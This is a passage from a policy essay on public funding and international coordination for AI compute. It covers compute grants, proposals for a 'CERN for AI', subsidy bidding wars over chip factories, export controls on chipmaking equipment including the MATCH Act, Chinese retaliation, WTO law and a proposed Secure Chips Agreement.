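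Cash is therefore better for small groups that need people or data, unless officials have reason to think the groups would misuse it. Computing time is more useful when chips are so scarce that a small group could not rent enough at a reasonable price, or when the government has spare capacity. It also makes some monitoring easier, since the provider can see how much each project uses. The Alignment Project combines cash and cloud credits, so it does not force every researcher into the same budget.

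### A "CERN for AI"

Some researchers want governments to pool their money in a shared AI laboratory. They name the idea after CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954. Chatham House describes CERN as a way to do fundamental research on a scale beyond any single country's means. The proposals differ greatly in what the AI laboratory would do.

The most detailed European plan is *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. It proposes spending €30–35 billion over three years on a laboratory that would develop frontier models and make trustworthiness its main mission. The laboratory would have one centre for researchers and up to five for computing. Companies could contribute money and build on its research, and participating governments would share the benefits.

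The four largest American technology companies plan to spend about 18 times the laboratory's three-year budget in 2026 alone. If half of the €35 billion went on Nvidia B300 chips, at the $40,000 each that Epoch AI assumes, it would buy about 500,000. Those would have roughly as much computing power as Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre today, but the largest private sites would probably be well ahead by the time the chips were running.

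The European Union has created something much smaller, called RAISE. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) describes it as the Commission's way of keeping its promise of a CERN for AI. RAISE connects existing institutions instead of building a new one, and its €107 million is about 0.3% of what Juijn and colleagues proposed. Much of the money may not reach projects until 2028 or 2029. The investor Nathan Benaich told Science|Business that EU investments in AI were "perpetually 10-100 times too small". RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

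Supporters of a single centre argue that a network cannot replace it. In *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), published by CESAER, a European association of technical universities, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens warn against diluting the original idea. The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* adds that managing a frontier training run requires concentrated effort in one organisation. Both arguments are persuasive if Europe wants to build frontier models, but smaller teams in different places can do much safety research.

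Others want a project that would include the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) outlines a plan to carry out all frontier training in one international facility. A separate agency would inspect countries' use of compute, and only countries that accepted its rules could import large numbers of chips. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as they approached human-level AI, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who supports an international project, admits in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the idea has a low "policy readiness level" because it lacks a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries.

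*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the politically realistic version of a CERN for AI, a new laboratory trying to catch up, would do little for safety, and that the version that would help most, a pause followed by a merger of the leading developers, is unrealistic. It instead recommends an international treaty with firm limits and an inspection agency. This argument assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement more than research, which supporters of a laboratory could dispute.

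The race model somewhat supports the distinction between the two versions. A merger removes competitors, while a new laboratory adds one and could increase the pressure on everyone to neglect safety. Europe might still want the laboratory for independence from American suppliers, but that benefit needs its own justification.

A shared laboratory that tested models and published safety methods, but did not train frontier models, would stay out of the race to build them. Renting 10,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost it about $175 million, more than the whole RAISE pilot costs but far less than a frontier laboratory does. The shared laboratory would need access to developers' best models, which governments could make a condition of subsidies or contracts.

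### Can officials know what will be useful?

The objection that planners rarely know which firms to back also applies to technologies. It is strong for choices between research methods, since nobody knows which approach to AI safety will succeed, but weaker for broad goals. Officials can know that hospitals would benefit from fewer computer break-ins without predicting which security software will be best.

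Governments can also expect many projects to fail. Suppose a programme gives ten projects €10 million each, nine achieve nothing, and the tenth prevents €200 million of damage. The programme has prevented twice as much damage as it cost, despite a success rate of only 10%. Schmitz argues in *Industrial Policy Conditionality* that governments should limit the cost of mistakes instead of trying to prevent them all. Paying in stages limits that cost because officials can stop a project before it has used its whole budget.

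Staged payments limit the money lost, but not the harm from a dangerous discovery. A project meant to detect new pathogens might also help someone design one. An expert review before the first payment is worth the delay for such projects, and the programme may need to restrict publication of their results even though it normally requires openness.

### When conditions drive applicants away

Each condition may be reasonable, but together they can make a subsidy too slow or expensive to be useful. Schmitz studied the EU's Important Projects of Common European Interest, which let governments support industries such as chips, batteries and cloud computing. The programme has allocated more than €37 billion since 2018, but approvals often take four to five years and 14 of the 27 member states have never taken part. A five-year wait would be longer than developers use a leading chip for frontier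 AI training.

The rules also exclude some of the best candidates. To qualify, projects often have to go beyond the best technology in the world, but TSMC keeps its newest technology in Taiwan, so it might never propose such a project in Europe. Other companies have kept their projects just below €50 million to avoid a rule that would let governments reclaim subsidies, which is another example of bunching.

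Schmitz recommends fewer detailed demands at the start and more checks on results later, especially where the technology is uncertain. The demands should also depend on the size of the award. A student who needs 500 chip-hours could sign a one-page form agreeing to publish the results, while a company that wants 10,000 chips for six months could reasonably face a security review and outside tests. Reid describes another option, in which companies choose from a menu of conditions. This is more flexible, but there is little evidence yet on how well it works, and companies will tend to pick conditions they already meet.

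### Preventing favoured firms from taking over

South Korea's support for heavy industry in the 1970s shows the benefits and risks of backing a few companies. Output in the favoured industries grew more than twice as much as in others, according to research cited by Mazzucato and Rodrik. Venugopalan, writing for a Harvard project on industrial policy, cites a World Bank estimate that the programme made the economy about 3 percent larger in the long run. But the family-controlled conglomerates that received much of the help became powerful enough to influence policy and too large for the government to let fail. A very large subsidy to one AI developer, which the race model supports on safety grounds, could have the same result.

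Smaller companies may be both safer and more effective recipients of subsidies. In a British programme for poorer regions, raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by about 10 percent. Most of the effect came from small companies, while large ones accepted the money and changed little. If the same is true of compute, a grant to a hyperscaler would have less effect than several grants to universities and startups.

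Clear selection rules also reduce favouritism. Italy ranked applicants for its regional subsidies partly by objective measures, such as expected jobs, and partly by local politicians' priorities. A later study found that relying more on the objective measures would have substantially lowered the cost per job. But safety research has no measure as simple as jobs, so someone has to judge the applications. Programmes can at least choose reviewers who have no financial interest in the applicants, rotate those reviewers regularly and publish their scores.

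A sunset clause ends a programme on a set date unless legislators renew it, so they have a regular chance to stop funding one that has failed or is no longer needed. However, recipients will lobby for renewal, and a company planning a data centre may decide not to build it if it thinks the support will end halfway through. The clause should therefore end new awards on the set date but leave existing contracts in force.

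Legislators also need reliable evidence before they vote. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) describe newer research that tests whether an industrial policy actually changed companies' behaviour. Evaluators can test compute grants in the same way if the programme plans for it from the start. When there are more good applications than chips, officials could fund the strongest and choose among the next group by lottery, and evaluators could compare the lottery's winners and losers two years later. Estimates of a subsidy's effect can change greatly once evaluators have proper records, as Georgia found with its data-centre exemption, so every award should require the recipient to provide those records.

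## Can countries stop their controls and subsidies from working against each other?

An export control or subsidy can lose much of its value when other governments respond. If several countries want the same chip factory, each has reason to outbid the others, and the company collects the extra money. If one country stops selling a machine to China, a supplier elsewhere may sell it instead. Governments have tried to solve these problems with threats, shared rules and trade law, but have had limited success so far.

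### Bidding for the same factory

Suppose a chipmaker will build one factory in one of two countries and has no preference between them. The factory would give its host $6 billion worth of knowledge and security of supply. Each government can offer $2 billion or nothing, and only the host pays. If the offers are equal, the chipmaker chooses at random. The table shows each country's average gain in billions of dollars.

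| | Country B offers nothing | Country B offers $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Country A offers nothing | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A gains 0, B gains 4 |
| Country A offers $2 billion | A gains 4, B gains 0 | A gains 2, B gains 2 |

Each government gains more by making the offer, whatever the other does. So both make it, and each ends up with $2 billion instead of $3 billion. The company gets $2 billion for a factory it would have built anyway. If the governments can keep raising their bids, they may go to nearly $6 billion, which would leave the winner with almost no gain. American states face the same problem when they compete for data centres.

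Real negotiations are harder to interpret. In 2023 Germany raised its offer for Intel's planned factories from €6.8 billion to about €10 billion, after Intel said costs had risen. Intel had also enlarged the project, so competition with other countries explains at most part of the increase.

Countries can also benefit from each other's factories. If chip supplies from Taiwan stopped, a factory in Arizona could help buyers in Germany too. A government that considers only its own buyers will pay too little for this extra capacity. An agreement should therefore limit how much governments bid against each other over location, while still letting them subsidize extra capacity. If the chipmaker in the example would lose $1 billion wherever it built, the two governments would do best to agree on a subsidy of about $1 billion.

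Small countries can rarely win subsidy contests. The Lowy Institute cites estimates that the European Union's industrial subsidies in 2019 were 32 times Australia's, and that American subsidies were nine times Australia's. But a country that only buys chips may gain from other countries' subsidies, which can make chips cheaper.

### Why a one-sided ban sends sales abroad

Suppose Chinese factories buy 100 etching machines a year, half from American companies and half from Japanese ones. The United States bans its exports, and the Japanese companies replace 40 of the 50 missing machines. American companies lose 50 sales a year, while Chinese factories get only 10 fewer machines. Japan also has more to lose by joining the ban. If each machine earns $5 million in profit, joining would cost Japanese companies $450 million a year, up from $250 million before the American ban.

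Lithography is different because no American company makes the most advanced machines. The United States therefore has few sales of its own to lose but needs Dutch cooperation. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. The current dispute is mostly about immersion machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light and a layer of water to print fine features. China uses them to make its best chips. ASML's only competitor in this market is Japan's Nikon.

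In 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines. The United States then restricted two older models, which it could do because ASML relies on American suppliers. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both in 2024. According to Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US*, the rules stayed the same and only the regulator changed.

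When BIS extended its control over foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with similar rules. The exemption rewarded cooperation but also let allied governments keep deciding which machines China could buy.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would take away much of that choice. The Senate's April version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), gives allies 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect as American ones. The government can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If an ally still refuses, the Commerce Department must apply US law to the ally's machines. The bill could reach almost any machine because it covers foreign products with "more than zero percent" American content.

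The April bill would ban sales of all immersion machines to China. It would also bar allied companies from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese plants and at any site run by companies such as Huawei and SMIC. The servicing ban would cover remote repairs, software updates and training, so machines that China already owns would gradually become less useful.

Two provisions of the bill limit the economic damage. Apart from a fixed list of equipment, the bill mostly covers tools for which China and other countries of concern cannot meet at least 75 percent of their own demand with machines of adequate quality. This avoids giving up sales of machines that China could easily replace. The countrywide ban also exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China, which should protect South Korean memory makers.

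Senator Kim's office, which supports the bill, argues that American controls fail if foreign suppliers follow looser rules. The argument is sound where those suppliers can replace American machines. Uniform rules would also benefit the United States commercially by protecting American toolmakers from losing business to Japanese competitors.

The version in the House's defence bill is softer. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who supports the controls, said it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy now (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). An earlier amendment had removed a blanket ban on one type of etching machine, according to Tom's Hardware.

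Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. That would be about half of ASML's Chinese business, if China's share of revenue would otherwise have stayed the same. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, which seems closer to a worst case. Both estimates predate the softer text. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron would face similar restrictions.

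To escape the April bill, a company would need a supply chain almost free of American technology. The bill covers machines with American parts, machines made with American technology or software, and machines containing chips that were presumably made with American tools. ASML could not quickly remove even the American parts, because it makes its light sources in San Diego. The threat of such controls still gives foreign toolmakers a reason to depend less on American suppliers, which could weaken American influence over them in the long run.

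### What the allies object to

The Dutch government shares the concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but in answers to parliament in June, the trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), objected mainly to the United States imposing its law on Dutch exports. European rules do not single out countries, and officials assess each application separately, whereas the MATCH Act calls for refusing every application from certain countries. Sjoerdsma also warned that such broad measures could weaken European companies' market position and make trade less predictable.

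The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma planned to return to Washington that week to lobby against the bill. The Netherlands still cooperates with the United States in other areas. Digital Pakistan reports that it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains, during Sjoerdsma's visit in June.

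The dispute is partly about money, because a ban on immersion machines would benefit every country that fears China's military, but Dutch and Japanese companies would bear most of the cost. The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" as the best path, yet it provides no money for them and only calls for officials to brief Congress on the options. Compensation could cost less overall than it seems if it prevents a long dispute with the Netherlands, the only country that makes extreme ultraviolet machines.

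### How China retaliates

China dominates the supply of several materials that chipmakers need. It produces nearly all the world's gallium and refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and precision equipment. China has often restricted exports of such materials soon after other countries imposed restrictions of their own.

| Chinese measure | What happened shortly before |
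|---|---|
| May 2023: operators of critical infrastructure may not buy Micron's memory chips | Japan announced controls on chipmaking equipment |
| August 2023: exporters need licences for gallium and germanium | The Netherlands published its equipment controls |
| December 2024: a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | The United States restricted memory and more equipment |
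| April 2025: exporters need licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them | The United States sharply raised tariffs |
| October 2025: wider rare-earth controls that also cover some foreign-made goods | The United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies |

China's October 2025 rules copied American law by covering products made abroad. A foreign product could need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value, and officials planned to review uses in advanced chips case by case. In November 2025 China suspended these rules and the December 2024 ban for about a year, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries. The April 2025 licence requirements remained in place.

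Buyers evade China's export controls, as they do American ones. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese antimony was reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico. The controls also encourage other countries to open mines and refineries, although these take years to build. The controls affect AI computing power mostly indirectly, because AI processors contain little of these materials, but a long shortage could delay the equipment that makes and connects the chips.

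Restrictions on buying American chips work differently, because they deprive Chinese companies of products they want. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large internet companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Such orders, and the later limits on H200 imports, help Washington limit China's access to American chips.

Companies in third countries may be unable to obey both sides. Sjoerdsma describes a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws with effects outside their own territory. China plans to list foreign organisations and people who help carry out such laws. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML could face American penalties for servicing a Chinese customer's machine and Chinese penalties for refusing.

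The Netherlands has already experienced this kind of pressure. In September 2025 its government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and some carmakers had to cut production. The Dutch government suspended its intervention in November. The dispute showed that China can hurt an ally's other industries, although it was not about AI.

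### What trade law allows

The World Trade Organization's main agreement on goods, GATT, requires each member to treat the others equally. It also generally forbids export bans, quotas and restrictive licences but permits export taxes. The US Constitution allows those restrictions but forbids export taxes, so Congress cannot impose an export tax on chips, the charge that would best fit trade law.

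GATT's security exception lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in circumstances that include war, an "emergency in international relations", and trade that supplies armed forces. The United States maintains that only the country concerned can judge whether the exception applies. WTO panels have rejected that view since 2019, when a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

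China challenged the chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to settle security questions. The two sides had to hold consultations before China could ask for a panel to rule on the dispute, and by late 2025 it had still not asked for one. A ruling in China's favour might achieve little, because the United States could stop it from taking effect by appealing. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges.

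China's restrictions could violate the same rules. In 2014 the United States, the European Union and Japan won a case against Chinese export quotas on rare earths, which China had defended as a conservation measure. China dropped the quotas the next year. It now describes its controls as security measures, which are harder to challenge.

The WTO prohibits two kinds of subsidy outright, those that depend on exporting and those that depend on using domestic goods instead of imports. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some Chinese local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips. If the report is accurate, these discounts look like a clear example of the second kind.

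A CHIPS Act grant for a factory is not automatically illegal. Another country would have to show that the grant harmed its industry, and could then impose a duty on the subsidised chips or seek a ruling. Rulings do not compensate for past losses, so a government can gain a lasting advantage before a case ends.

### Do these policies harm other countries unfairly?

Susan Aaronson, a trade scholar at George Washington University, argues in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025) that some governments have adopted "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies, which benefit one country at others' expense. She includes export controls on chips, requirements to use local suppliers, and computing subsidies that exclude foreign companies among these policies. Such policies can break the norm of equal treatment even if officials do not intend to discriminate, and over time they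 can reduce trust between governments.

Aaronson finds that these policies tend to help countries that already have large technology companies. Poorer countries have less money, data and expertise, and may find it harder to develop AI for their own needs. Most cannot match sums like the $40 billion that Saudi Arabia announced plans to invest in AI companies. The evidence is qualitative, and Aaronson calls the cases selective, so the article is better evidence of this harm than of its size.

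Supporters of the controls reply that security justifies harm to a rival. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) says chipmaking tools support China's military modernisation. Trade agreements contain security exceptions for such cases, as Aaronson acknowledges. If a sale would increase the risk of war, blocking it could also benefit countries that had no part in the sale.

A loss to another country is therefore too broad a test, because ordinary competition causes such losses too. A more useful test is whether all the countries together end up worse off. They do when they bid for a factory that a company would build anyway, since they pay more and get nothing extra. A ban on sales to a weapons laboratory may not leave them worse off. Security is a weak justification for measures that mainly redirect business, such as the AI Diffusion Rule's advantages for American cloud companies, or for restrictions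 that a government will lift in return for money.

### Publishing and limiting subsidies

Governments need to be able to count subsidies before they can limit them. WTO members have to report theirs, but many do so late or not at all. The WTO, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the OECD have started a joint inventory. The Lowy Institute cites a private count of more than 18,000 subsidy programmes in China, the United States and the European Union since 2008, although estimates of their value vary widely depending on the method.

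In 2022 the United States and the European Union agreed to share information about their chip subsidies, and later extended the arrangement. Sharing this information can prevent a company from exaggerating what a rival government has offered. But governments still have a reason to bid, and one that learns of a rival's real offer may beat it. Countries outside the main blocs would lose little if the figures were published. A government in Vietnam or Kenya could see what it was competing against and use the figures as evidence in a trade complaint.

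Binding limits on subsidies would do more. The European Union already restrains its members by requiring the Commission to approve large national subsidies. For chip factories, the Commission has generally asked whether the project needs the money and whether the amount exceeds the minimum required. A wider agreement could use the same test, which would allow subsidies for extra capacity but not for moving a factory from one country to another.

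Allies have agreed on limits before, in export finance. Since 1978, a group of mostly rich countries has followed an OECD arrangement that sets minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods for government-backed export loans. China does not take part, and as an outsider it can undercut these limits.

Countries that cannot afford to compete on subsidies would benefit most from limits on them. However, a poor country may need to offer more than a rich one to make up for unreliable electricity or a lack of suppliers, so a fair agreement would give it a higher limit.

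### Controlling exports together

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through a committee called CoCom, in which every member could block an exception. Even so, a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has more than 40 members, and any of them, including Russia, can block updates to its control lists. A small group of countries that make chips and chipmaking machines could agree more easily on controls for AI hardware.

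Such a group could decide together which machines to restrict, review the list as Chinese products improve, and share the losses. In the etching example, a joint ban deprives China of all 100 machines and costs each side's companies $250 million. If the United States values the ban more than Japan does, it can pay part of Japan's loss and both can still gain. Agreeing on rules this way would take longer than the MATCH Act's 150 days, but governments that helped write the rules would have more reason to enforce them.

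Outsiders would get one set of rules instead of several, which would help a Malaysian company that sells to both America and Europe. But they would have fewer alternative suppliers if the group refused them, and no vote on its decisions. An appeals process open to buyers in any country would partly make up for this.

### The American AI Exports Program

The United States also wants other countries to choose American AI over Chinese AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that offer complete packages abroad, including chips, data-centre equipment, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. The government can offer these companies loans, loan guarantees and equity investments, but they still have to follow export controls.

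The programme complements the controls, because a country that can buy American chips on good terms has less reason to turn to Huawei. But it could also start another subsidy race if China responds with cheaper loans. Suppose the American government lends a buyer $1 billion at 3 percent interest when a bank would charge 6 percent, saving the buyer $30 million in the first year. China could then offer 2 percent, and the OECD limits would restrain only the American loan.

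A country outside the main blocs could use this competition to get better terms, but it might also receive a package it only partly needs. If a ministry that wants chips also gets an American cloud service and model, switching suppliers later could be expensive. The order on Anthropic's models also showed how suddenly Washington can withdraw access. The programme would be more useful if buyers could choose the parts separately. It offers least to countries that cannot afford the package even with a cheap loan.

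### Chips in return for safety rules

The proposed Secure Chips Agreement would make a country's access to advanced chips depend on how it regulates AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. A new International AI Agency would check whether each country properly oversaw its largest training runs. Only countries that passed could import large numbers of the most advanced chips.

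Belfield proposes four stages. Suppliers would first record every advanced chip in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. Inspectors would then audit the record of who held each chip, and manufacturers would later add security features to the hardware. Members would wait until the last stage to withhold chips from countries that rejected the safety rules. Chips become outdated quickly, so a country that stockpiled them could not avoid the rules for long.

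Belfield acknowledges that restrictions encourage smuggling and domestic substitutes, but says existing controls already do. China might see the agreement as hostile, but the agreement would offer it a way to regain access, unlike today's controls. The proposal's main advantage is that it targets dangerous conduct instead of nationality and gives every country a reason to improve its oversight.

The agreement would need the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to act together, and the MATCH Act dispute shows how difficult that can be. The American government would also have to accept outside checks on its own companies and give up some bargaining power. In November 2025 it allowed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, under security conditions it had set itself. It has little reason to let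 an international agency decide on such sales when it can approve them alone.

Belfield expects countries such as these two to resent a system that lets only some countries have advanced chips. Most poorer countries would not reach the limits soon, because the agreement would exempt small-scale computing. They could still benefit if the agency shared AI tools and safety expertise, as Belfield's proposed mandate requires. A country that wanted a large data centre would first have to pay for regulators and inspections, so the agreement would be fairer if richer members helped pay.
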